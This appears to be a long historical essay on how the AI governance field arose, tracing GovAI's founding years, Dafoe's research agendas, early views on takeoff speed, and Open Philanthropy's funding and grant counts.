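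Bostrom thus had money for AI policy research eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The match can explain why Dafoe got in touch in 2016, but not why Bostrom already had a policy project. The success of *Superintelligence* is a more likely cause of that project, and Sandberg reports that the institute's funding rose substantially afterwards.

Sandberg also gives an intellectual reason for the move into governance. People at the institute increasingly thought that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting developers to build and use AI safely was a separate set of problems. That argument applies whether takeoff lasts a week or twenty years. Sandberg was writing several years later and warned that his history was biased and incomplete, but the 2015 grant supports this part of it, since it covered both technical research and policy.

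### Why sources give different founding years

Dafoe set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale in 2016. Ben Garfinkel, who now leads GovAI, was a founding member. In 2017 Dafoe joined the Future of Humanity Institute and established the Governance of AI Program there. The program became the Center (later respelled "Centre") for the Governance of AI in 2018. GovAI wrote in its 2018 annual report that the new name was meant to signal how much the group had grown and how much more it planned to grow.

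Writers can therefore defend 2016, 2017 or 2018 as the founding year. GovAI's own history gives 2018, but its report for 2024 dates its work from 2016. Sandberg treats 2017 as the year when the field acquired a name, a plan and a home. The plan was Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018). Its date is also ambiguous, because the title page gives July 2017 for the first draft and 27 August 2018 for version 1.0. The name may also be older than 2018, since Dafoe and Wiblin both used it in the interview.

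All these dates are years before ChatGPT, but the choice of starting date affects the takeoff explanation. The change in 2018 was largely one of name, so treating that year as GovAI's beginning could make it seem connected to that February's essays on gradual takeoff.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

Wiblin asked Dafoe why so many people had become interested in AI governance, and suggested AlphaGo and *Superintelligence* as possible causes. Dafoe agreed that both had mattered a great deal. He thought interest in governance had grown for the same reasons as interest in AI safety, but about two years later. AI researchers were likely to notice the problem first because they worked more closely with the technology than social scientists and policymakers did.

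Dafoe illustrated the delay with two Future of Life Institute conferences. At the first, in Puerto Rico in 2015, hardly any researchers worked openly on AI safety. He repeated a story about a doctoral student and supervisor who met there, neither having known that the other was interested in the subject. By the second, at Asilomar in California in 2017, safety researchers had agendas and leading laboratories were working on the problem. Several people at Asilomar remarked that "AI strategy", as they often called governance, was where safety had been two years earlier.

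The field was small. Dafoe told Wiblin that it had no conference of its own and no standard paper to give newcomers. People who wanted to join could start by emailing someone, such as his colleague Carrick Flynn. The group had spent so much time speaking at events and building a community that it had little left for research. Dafoe expected a much more substantial research community within two years.

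The two-year figure is only an impression that several people shared, and it matches the time between the conferences. It also doesn't fit Bostrom's group very well. The Future of Life Institute funded Bostrom's policy centre in 2015, the same year it made its first AI safety grants, so people already in this circle took up safety and policy at about the same time. The delay is more believable for outsiders like Dafoe, who had to hear about the problem from someone else.

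If Dafoe was right about the common cause, "governance turn" is a slightly misleading name for what happened at Oxford. Concern about AI spread from computer scientists to political scientists and lawyers, who worked on the parts they understood, and nobody had to give up technical research or change their views about takeoff. This fits the explanation based on timelines, which predicts that safety and governance research would grow together.

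Dafoe's interview also gives some support to the explanation based on general interest in AI. He said that joining the field was less risky for an academic career than it looked, because industry, governments and philanthropists all wanted people with this expertise. He found that almost all the political scientists he talked to considered the project worthwhile, though their discipline preferred methods poorly suited to studying the future. Someone could have joined for these reasons without having a view about superintelligence.

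### Staff and grants

In the interview, Dafoe said the group had almost a dozen people. The annual reports count only full-time or core researchers, which helps explain why their first figure is lower. The 2018 report also mentions a network of affiliates but doesn't give its size.

| Year | Core team | Affiliates and collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 full-time researchers | Not stated |
| 2019 | 7 researchers | 16 |
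| 2020 | 9 researchers | 21 |
| October 2021 | 10 people, including the president and operations staff | 18 |

Many more people wanted to do this work than GovAI could take on. GovAI reported that its first summer fellowship, in 2019, attracted over 250 applications for five places. Its small staff is therefore a poor measure of interest in the subject, especially since most of its wider network worked elsewhere.

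Open Philanthropy paid for much of the growth. In July 2017, it awarded Yale two gifts for Dafoe's research, according to *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* by Good Ventures, the foundation that has provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. The gifts covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he worked at Oxford. A grant to Oxford for the same research followed in 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

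| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Yale, for Dafoe's research | $299,320 |
| 2018 | Oxford, for Dafoe's research | £323,646 (about $430,000) |
| May 2020 | GovAI, for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher | $450,000 |
| By July 2022 | GovAI, for building the field | $2,537,600 |
| June 2025 | GovAI, general support | $2,800,000 |

These sums exclude money that reached Dafoe's group through the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy's general grant to the institute in 2017 paid for part of the governance programme. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded the institute far more, up to £13.4 million over three years. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists keeping and attracting staff for the governance programme among the award's largest purposes, alongside biosecurity and a training scheme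 for young researchers.

For comparison, the Oxford Martin School, the institute's original backer, had given it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. With a funder that shared its aims, the institute could hire people to study subjects that ordinary academic funders would have considered odd.

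Dafoe's group also had other funders. For 2018, GovAI lists funding from the Leverhulme Trust, $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund that it shared with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. The European Research Council was a funder in 2020. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 the group had received more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

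Grants explain the group's growth better than its beginning, because Open Philanthropy's first grant for Dafoe's own research came a year after the group started at Yale. Without such grants, the group might have remained a professor with a few students.

### What the centre produced

GovAI published or contributed to more than ten pieces of research in 2018. They included Dafoe's agenda, which set out the questions he thought the field should answer, and two reports that drew wide attention. More than 50 news outlets covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which examined how criminals and hostile states might use AI and suggested ways to predict, prevent and limit the damage. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding compared China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology and devised an index of countries' potential in AI.

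The following year Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and deliberate misuse. They argued that AI can also change political and economic conditions in ways that put careful, well-meaning leaders under pressure to make dangerous decisions. Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share a substantial part of their profits if they captured an extremely large share of the world economy.

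In January 2019 GovAI's Zhang and Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 Americans' views on AI, which they had conducted with the polling company YouGov. Few people had studied the subject, so they asked about many issues instead of examining one closely. They asked about automation at work, international cooperation, which organisations people trusted to develop and regulate AI, and how important and how likely various governance problems were. They also compared American opinion over time and with opinion in other countries.

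In a related report for the Brookings Institution, which GovAI summarises, Zhang wrote that an overwhelming majority of Americans thought AI should be carefully managed, but that they agreed much less about what that meant in practice for issues such as police use of face recognition, social media companies' algorithms and autonomous weapons. Americans therefore supported careful management almost four years before ChatGPT, but it is easy to agree with such a general statement, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much they cared.

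A shared view of takeoff is hard to infer from this list. A survey of public opinion is most useful if voters will have time to influence what happens, as they would in a gradual takeoff, although questions about jobs and policing mattered in 2019 regardless of takeoff speed. O'Keefe wrote a technical report on legal agreements that could survive a turbulent transition to advanced AI, a problem that is more pressing if the transition is abrupt. In 2020 Garfinkel examined the claim that economic history points towards an explosion in growth. In GovAI's report that year, Dafoe wrote that the group was highly uncertain about the problem and should therefore build many kinds of expertise.

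Some of the work led to new institutions or rules within AI research. Dafoe and researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere proposed "cooperative AI", the study of how to build machines that help people and other machines cooperate. Their proposal led to a $15 million philanthropic foundation. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss their work's effects on society, GovAI researchers and their colleagues wrote a guide to help them do it.

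### Leaving Oxford

GovAI became independent in 2021 after DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that Oxford would not let Dafoe hold both posts, and that the group's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment there. The group had already considered setting up a non-profit, which would have lower administrative costs and could do more kinds of work. Most of its members were by then at other universities, companies and think tanks.

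Sandberg says more bluntly that the group left to escape the bureaucracy of Oxford's philosophy faculty. From 2020, the faculty had stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and much of the large 2018 award remained unspent. According to one administrator, the institute had to read and write 308 emails to receive one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved.

The two accounts are compatible. Dafoe's job offer explains why GovAI left in 2021, and the faculty's restrictions help explain why it had been thinking about leaving. GovAI had a reason to be tactful in its announcement, since several of its people still needed the university's permission to take part. Sandberg wrote after the institute had closed, so he had less reason to hold back.

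One reader of the announcement saw a conflict of interest, because Dafoe would help lead a group that studied how governments should regulate AI companies while working for one of them. Markus Anderljung of GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the decision, and that no single sector would have a majority on the board. Anderljung also said that the group had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. When GovAI relaunched that October, Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become its president, an advisory role.

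By April 2026, GovAI's team page listed at least 15 people in recruitment, operations and executive support alone, more than its entire core team in 2021. Applications to its main fellowship grew more than a hundredfold in the three years to 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. Dafoe remains an affiliate and, according to GovAI, is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind.

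## What did the early governance agendas assume about the speed of AI progress?

In his August 2018 research agenda, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from then, a leading AI laboratory sees a major advance coming. The laboratory expects that a big push would let it develop new superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in cyber operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis, science or AI research itself. Nobody knows which will come first or how hard it will be to make the systems safe. Dafoe called the scenario "urgent, though not implausible", and defined the AI governance problem as preparing for it and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

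The 6 to 24 months in Dafoe's scenario run from when a laboratory realises that a breakthrough is near to when it achieves it. Takeoff after that might last a week or a decade, so the scenario does not assume a fast one. Dafoe also allowed for small advances that become transformative only in combination. The scenario is mainly about how little warning the world might get. For the sake of argument, it also assumes very short timelines, with everything happening within three years. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which Dafoe cited, the median respondent gave about a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within a decade, and 25 per cent within two. Dafoe warned that these forecasts were not especially reliable.

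A few pages later, he wrote that transformative changes might come suddenly or might arrive gradually over the coming decades, which would make them easier to anticipate and govern, but he didn't estimate how likely either was. He also defined "transformative AI" more broadly than Open Philanthropy had, counting any AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, even if the change fell short of another industrial revolution. AI could meet that definition well before it reached general human ability, and so before takeoff began.

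Dafoe named four possible catastrophes: superhuman AI that does not share human values, lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, and a slow loss of values as competitors give up what they care about to keep pace with rivals. Only the first resembles the usual fast-takeoff story. He thought that without the right institutions, perhaps only "a technical miracle" would get the world through safely.

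### Why Dafoe began with rapid progress

The technical part of the agenda starts with the possibility of sudden improvement across a wide range of tasks. Dafoe wanted researchers to study which kinds of AI people might build and in what order, for example whether AI that gives wise advice would arrive before AI that could win a war with a single cyberattack. He started with sudden improvement because there would be little point in studying the order if most of these abilities arrived "at the same explosive moment".

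The rest of the agenda would still be useful. Dafoe's questions about races between countries, and about what governments should build together if they can cooperate, would arguably be more pressing if everything happened at once.

He listed several overlapping ways progress could be rapid. Many tasks may depend on a single underlying ability. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had already improved image recognition, translation and game playing, which had looked like separate problems. A better method of applying lessons from one task to another might have the same effect on a larger scale.

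Progress may also need several inputs that are of little use without one another. Dafoe illustrated this in a footnote with the formula

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z),

in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs. He left the inputs unnamed, but we can think of them as algorithms (X), training data (Y) and computing power (Z). If X is 0 while Y and Z are 1, progress is 0, however good the data and computers are. Raising X to 1 raises progress to 1, which Dafoe called unjamming a bottleneck. If X and Y are both 0 and Z is 1, the computing power is an overhang, a stock of something useful that has no effect until the other inputs catch up.

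If X rises slowly from 0 to 1, progress rises just as slowly. Progress jumps only if the missing input arrives suddenly, as when somebody releases a large dataset for a task that lacked one. The other inputs limit the size of the jump, so if Y and Z are at 0.3, a sudden rise in X from 0 to 1 would raise progress only to 0.3. An overhang therefore makes a breakthrough more powerful, but anyone who expects a fast takeoff still has to explain why the breakthrough would be abrupt.

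Dafoe suggested several possible overhangs. A new algorithm might run immediately on existing computers, or an aggressive system might seize poorly secured ones. Researchers might have overlooked simple algorithmic improvements. And the internet was full of text, including science textbooks, that no machine could yet understand. The last idea gained support less than six months later, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned from such text. But companies then took years to exploit that text, so this overhang did not produce a sudden jump.

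AI might also become good enough at AI research to speed up work on its successors. In another footnote, Dafoe made this more precise with the phrase "autoregressive parameter persistently above 1". Roughly, the parameter is the size of each improvement divided by the size of the one before. Suppose the first improvement is worth one unit. If the parameter is 0.9, the improvements shrink, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 10 units:

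1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If each improvement is 1.1 times as large as the one before, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as large as the first. This ratio alone does not determine how fast takeoff would be in calendar time. Fifty generations of AI would take about a year if each took a week, and fifty years if each took a year.

Dafoe referred readers to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI for arguments that progress would be rapid. For opposing arguments, he cited Hanson, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and the essays by Grace and Christiano from that February. He observed that most mainstream thinking assumed the sceptical view, and that progress in AI and other technologies had tended to be gradual and uneven.

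Dafoe spent much longer on how progress could be rapid than on why it might not be, which could suggest he leaned that way. But many of his readers would have been social scientists who were new to these ideas and needed more explanation. He also thanked both Yudkowsky and Grace, and he may have been neutral partly out of tact.

Dafoe's case for governance does not depend on a gradual takeoff. In a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, he discussed the conjecture that making AI safe is fairly easy if developers have enough time to test the finished system, and almost impossible if they don't. He quoted a version that put the time needed at two years in *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for machine-learning researchers. If the conjecture is right, a great deal depends on whether developers can wait, and a company or country racing against others may feel that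 it can't. On this argument, governance matters because somebody has to create the time for testing, and a fast takeoff would leave less of it.

### Flynn's advice to wait

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) is useful evidence because it was published in September 2017, five months before Christiano's essay. Flynn ran recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme. He told effective altruists that researchers did not yet know enough to recommend many concrete policies. He could not say whether governments should fund more AI research, set up national laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He was confident only that governments should pay for safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested research projects run jointly by several governments.

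Flynn therefore advised most people to build their skills and find influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act once the strategy became clear. He warned that there might be only "a very narrow window of time" for this, depending on how quickly researchers answered the basic questions and how soon advanced AI arrived. This warning was about timelines, and he did not say how long takeoff would last. He meant his recommendations to be useful in most of the scenarios he thought probable.

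Takeoff comes up in an endnote, where Flynn quoted Garfinkel's example of a basic question nobody had answered. AI might improve steadily, one piece at a time, as industrial technology did, or it might jump from roughly its 2017 level to being better than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought a transition unlike either extreme was more likely. He wanted a good list of scenarios so that researchers could say a given policy would help in two of them but not in a third, and he said AI strategy was "not there yet."

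The people about to form GovAI thus already saw takeoff speed as an open question that mattered for policy. Garfinkel's remark also weakens the takeoff explanation. If he and his colleagues had not worked out which policies suited which kind of takeoff, they probably did not enter governance because they had settled on one kind.

A reader objected that waiting was also risky, because people who cared less about getting the answer right would gain influence by making recommendations in the meantime. The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", so it shows only what Flynn thought in 2017.

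### A paper that took superintelligence for granted

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn began a more speculative paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, in 2016, revised it in 2018 and published it as a book chapter in 2020. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and considered what good policy would then require. They supposed that the first superintelligent machines might quickly build better ones, and that economic growth might become hundreds or thousands of times faster. Of the early governance texts, this one leans furthest towards a fast takeoff, but a footnote cites surveys in which AI researchers gave a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within 30 years, which leaves room for a very gradual takeoff.

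Bostrom and colleagues considered how superintelligence should change each political ideology, because they did not want to choose between them. For someone who gives economic equality a weight of X under present conditions, they looked for a simple rule, f(X), for the weight that person should give it once superintelligence is close. The rule might, for instance, add the same amount to everyone's initial weight. They called this a "vector field" because it resembles a map covered in arrows that show which direction to move from each starting point.

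Some of Bostrom and colleagues' conclusions depend on takeoff speed. Countries usually need years or decades to agree on good rules and set up institutions. Bostrom and colleagues therefore wanted governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements much faster than they can negotiate a treaty. As an alternative, they accepted slowing AI development until ordinary decision-making could keep up. Neither would be nearly as urgent in a takeoff lasting 20 years.

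The paper's other conclusions hold whether a superintelligent machine takes a month or a generation to develop. One of its examples is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligent machine that might kill everyone, she bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she receive part of the benefit.

Faster growth also changes when a guaranteed income becomes affordable, but it has little bearing on whether the policy is a good one. Giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year from 5 per cent of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about 210 years. Hanson has argued that after human-level AI the economy could double every year or even every month, which would shorten the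 wait to between six months and six years.

Bostrom and colleagues became more cautious in their claims about superintelligence as they revised the paper. An earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, began by saying that superintelligence could plausibly arrive in the coming decades or century. The 2018 version opens by calling it a speculative prospect. The change concerns whether and when superintelligence will arrive, not how abrupt they expected takeoff to be.

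### Risks from the AI of 2017

Dafoe warned that the AI of 2017 could already cause mass unemployment, monopoly, repression and nuclear instability, none of which requires superintelligence. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he explained how some of these harms might arise. A company with many customers gets more data, which improves its algorithm and brings in more customers, so newcomers struggle to compete. Countries without an AI giant of their own might then abandon free trade to protect one, as they have done for carmakers and aircraft manufacturers. Many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on the public, but rulers with autonomous weapons might not need soldiers' cooperation. Satellites and undersea sensors might expose mobile missile launchers and submarines, while very fast missiles would leave leaders less time to decide whether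 an attack was real.

Dafoe's slides added military advantage and accidents in essential systems that depend on AI to the list of dangers. He called these outcomes plausible but did not estimate how likely they were, and mass unemployment from the AI of 2017 alone seems unlikely. Still, none of them involves takeoff, so this part of his case for governance holds at any takeoff speed.

Dafoe linked these risks to the long-term ones, saying in Boston that long-term problems often looked like near-term problems magnified a hundredfold, and that the near term was often the best place to act on them.

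GovAI's best-known early publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), also dealt with near-term dangers. Twenty-six people wrote it, including Dafoe, Flynn and Garfinkel. Their co-authors' organisations included OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a defence think tank in Washington). Dafoe cited the report in his agenda for its discussion of whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in the near future.

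Criminals can use AI to break into computers whatever happens after machines reach human level, so the case for defending against them does not depend on a particular view of takeoff. That case is weaker only for someone who expects takeoff so soon and so fast that ordinary crime hardly matters. The report came out on 20 February 2018, four days before Christiano's essay, so the essay cannot have prompted it.

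### Did Dafoe become a gradualist?

In his September 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe explicitly connected takeoff to governance. He described three perspectives on advanced AI. From the superintelligence perspective, the main problem is one or a few machine agents vastly more capable than people. Dafoe thought this perspective was most useful for understanding a fast takeoff.

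In what he called the ecology perspective, the world contains many kinds of AI systems, some of them more like services or companies than agents. One of his examples was Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace human workers without a single moment when superintelligence takes over. The other came from Eric Drexler, who studies the long-term effects of technology and expected many narrow AI services, each superhuman at its own task.

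The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to steam power or electricity. Dafoe thought it was closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts. It draws attention to harms for which no single person is to blame, which Dafoe called structural risks. The combustion engine, for example, made urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change possible, but nobody could have prevented them by fixing one faulty engine or stopping one malicious driver.

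He then said that the more someone worries about a superintelligent agent, especially one that emerges soon through rapid self-improvement, the more they should focus on technical safety and on the few groups most likely to build it. Someone who gives more weight to the other two perspectives should expect existing institutions to shape the outcome, and should work more with social scientists and policymakers. This is close to Scott Alexander's 2022 argument. It is the best evidence in these texts for the takeoff explanation because it comes from a founder of the field.

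But Dafoe wrote it four years after he began working on AI. He called the perspectives "not mutually exclusive" and, rather than choosing one, recommended a broad portfolio of work because nobody knew which dangers would matter most. He also saw governance problems within the superintelligence perspective. Developers might race to build a superintelligent machine, and whoever built it would have to decide how to share control of it and the wealth it created.

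The table compares the essay with the earlier texts.

| Text | Assumption about takeoff | Would its case for governance survive the opposite assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues, begun in 2016 | Leans towards fast | Mostly. A gradual takeoff would weaken the argument for very rapid political decisions |
| Flynn, September 2017 | Neither; the worry is timelines | Yes. Skills and influence are useful at either speed |
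| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Neither needed for near-term misuse | Yes, unless takeoff is both very near and very fast |
| Dafoe, August 2018 | Neither; considers both | Yes. A fast takeoff would remove the point of studying the order in which abilities arrive |
| Dafoe, September 2020 | Neither; considers both | Yes. The balance would shift between leading developers and wider institutions |

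None of these texts assumes that takeoff will be gradual. Only one leans either way, and although it leans towards a fast takeoff, it still discusses policy at length. This fits the timelines explanation better, since that explanation predicts plans that leave the speed of takeoff open.

Dafoe's emphasis may have shifted between 2018 and 2020. The 2018 agenda opens with a laboratory that may be months away from superhuman abilities, while the 2020 essay opens with AI already in use for surveillance, weapons, lending and criminal sentencing. Dafoe also wrote that he differed from some other longtermists in stressing the need to prepare for "more conventional scenarios".

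Most of the ideas were older, though. Dafoe had already called AI a general-purpose technology in his interview with Wiblin, and the 2018 agenda warns of "systemic risks" that resemble the later structural ones. His 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, presented both the general-purpose view and structural risks, but still put "Rapid and broad progress?" at the top of his list of technical questions. The 2020 essay gives no new estimate of takeoff speed and mentions no change of mind. He may have moved towards gradualism along with others in his circle, but the texts show only that he gave more space to possibilities he had taken seriously since 2017.

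Dafoe's view of the purpose of research also suited uncertainty about how fast takeoff would be. He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written answers, such as trained people, credibility and connections. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But when governments tried to negotiate it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, personalities and technical details that nobody could have planned for decades earlier. Dafoe concluded that any detailed plan for the international control of AI would almost certainly fail if written many years in advance. He wanted experts who could adapt their knowledge when the time came and whom people in power already trusted. That trust would matter even more in a takeoff lasting a few days, because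 there would be no time to earn it.

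## Why did Open Philanthropy fund AI governance, and what did it pay for?

Dafoe's group could expand because Open Philanthropy had already decided to make AI a priority. Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives an early version of its reasoning. It reports a "shallow investigation", a brief look at whether a problem deserves a longer one. The staff thought that people might build systems this century that could do many or all human intellectual tasks, and that misuse or accidents might then cause a catastrophe. They suggested that a philanthropist could pay for technical research, or for research and education in law, ethics, economics and policy. Open Philanthropy was therefore considering governance work a year before Dafoe started his group at Yale.

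The staff also worried that progress might be "surprisingly rapid, leaving society underprepared for the transition". They summarised Bostrom's argument that takeoff could be very quick, but didn't commit to his view. A narrower AI, such as a system that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might change the world so much before general AI arrived that the risks would look quite different. If takeoff speed influenced this early interest in policy, the worry was that takeoff might be fast.

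Other dangers in the overview did not depend on takeoff. The staff thought a country might stop trusting nuclear deterrence if it merely expected AI to manage a rival's military strategy. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu, told them this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made it a major focus, so a new funder had room to support different work.

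### Karnofsky's case in 2016

Open Philanthropy judges causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing) and tractability (how much good more money could do). In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky rated AI extremely high for importance, high for neglectedness and reasonable for tractability.

Karnofsky based the first rating on very high stakes and his estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A 10 per cent chance makes preparation only a tenth as valuable as it would be if the technology were certain to arrive in that time, but he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh this. He regarded 20 years as urgent because a foundation may have to support an institution for a long time before the institution achieves anything.

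In his background post that May, Karnofsky wrote that without this estimate AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority. Funders rarely explain what they would have done if they had believed something else, so this is unusually direct evidence that a belief about timelines was a motive.

Karnofsky admitted that the estimate had thin support. In the survey he considered most useful, leading AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 per cent chance of machines doing most human jobs as well as people. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with his technical advisers about which obstacles remained, though he recognised that the three advisers, who were young researchers and his friends, were not a representative sample. He was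 highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at at least 1 per cent.

Karnofsky discussed the speed of AI progress in one short paragraph of the main 2016 post. He wrote that the risks "could be amplified if AI capabilities improved relatively rapidly and unexpectedly", because society would find it harder to prepare. He thought this might happen if a few breakthroughs turned out to apply very widely, though it also might not. His argument did not depend on this possibility, but he said AI would not have had the same priority without the 20-year estimate.

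Karnofsky was less inclined to fund work on the widespread unemployment and increased inequality that AI might cause, partly because he thought these problems would probably develop gradually and give people chances to respond. He also thought them less extreme and less neglected than misuse or accidents. Although he was comparing kinds of risk rather than kinds of takeoff, his reasoning runs against the argument that gradual takeoff makes governance more worthwhile. It resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs.

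Karnofsky also saw the field as neglected. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2015. Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, but by 2016 he had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He wanted more institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments, companies and individual researchers should respond to the different ways transformative AI might arrive. They could also work with AI researchers to identify early signs of which scenario was becoming more likely. He suggested the misuse of surveillance and drones as a practical place to start.

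Tractability had long been his main doubt, because transformative AI might be more than 100 years away and early work might be wasted. By 2016 he was fairly sure that useful technical research was possible. He thought the same of policy research but called that view preliminary. He and his colleagues had asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle for their views and spoken to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

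### The danger of acting too early

Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good. It could delay useful, low-risk systems, or drive research underground or abroad. Funding people to study misuse might make regulation more likely, since they would have an incentive to draw as much attention as possible to their subject. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks at all.

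He decided to look for policy researchers anyway, because AI risk had already received so much publicity, some of it exaggerated, that he thought governments might well regulate too early. He wanted institutions that could give governments credible advice on whether and when to intervene, even if their advice for the foreseeable future was not to intervene.

So Open Philanthropy was originally interested in governance partly because it wanted to prevent bad governance. None of the usual explanations for the field's growth predicts this very well, though it gives some support to the explanation based on general interest in AI, since Karnofsky was responding to what the press and officials might do as well as to the technology.

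### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky had known about AI risk for years without wanting to fund work on it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from September 2016, he recalled first hearing the arguments in 2007 from followers of Yudkowsky. He found the arguments fascinating, but assumed that if the problem were serious, qualified experts would have said so. In a long criticism of MIRI published in 2012, he suggested that advanced AI might be a "tool" that people consult rather than an "agent" that pursues its own goals, and guessed that this was why computer scientists weren't worried.

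He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed to have no particular answer to the arguments. Most were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that getting machines to share human values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that he had not missed any strong objections.

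Technical progress also influenced him. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, made agents look easier to build than he had supposed, and deep learning made it harder to see how a system reached its decisions. He had also come to think better of effective altruists and of how MIRI was run. During 2015 he "significantly changed [his] mind about how soon we should expect transformative AI". This was before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the match cannot have caused the change.

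Karnofsky does not list takeoff speed among his reasons. He had read a book that argues for a fairly quick takeoff, and may have absorbed more of that argument than he mentioned, but he stressed how experts reacted to the book. His account is good evidence because he wrote it soon after the events and it is largely an admission of a mistake. In it he explains his interest in AI risk as a whole, but says much less about why some of the money went to governance.

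### Thirty-seven grants

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, published a list in December 2020 of 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on governance. Many recipients also did technical or other work, so he guessed how much of each grant had supported governance. The guesses were rough and played no official role in budgeting. Sorted by year, they look like this:

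| Year | Over 90% governance | 35–90% | Under 35% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

The list leaves out at least one payment, the $100,000 that Good Ventures records for the Future of Life Institute in October 2019. That payment would probably belong in the "under 35%" column with the institute's other grants. The count of 22 would stay the same.

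The number of governance grants Open Philanthropy made fell almost to zero in 2019 and then multiplied in 2020. The amount of money followed nearly the opposite pattern, because the one large governance grant of 2019 was the $55 million that founded CSET, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

| Year | Grants over 90% governance | Money |
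|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | $1.8 million for the Yale and UCLA grants |
| 2018 | 3 | $0.8 million for the Wilson Center and Dafoe's work at Oxford |
| 2019 | 1 | $55 million for CSET |
| 2020 | 14 | $1.6 million for six of the grants |

These eleven grants total about $59.3 million, and CSET received 93 per cent of it. CSET almost certainly received most of the money from all 22 governance grants too. For its share to fall to half, the eleven grants not in the table would have to average about $4.6 million each, three times the size of the UCLA grant, the next largest in the table.

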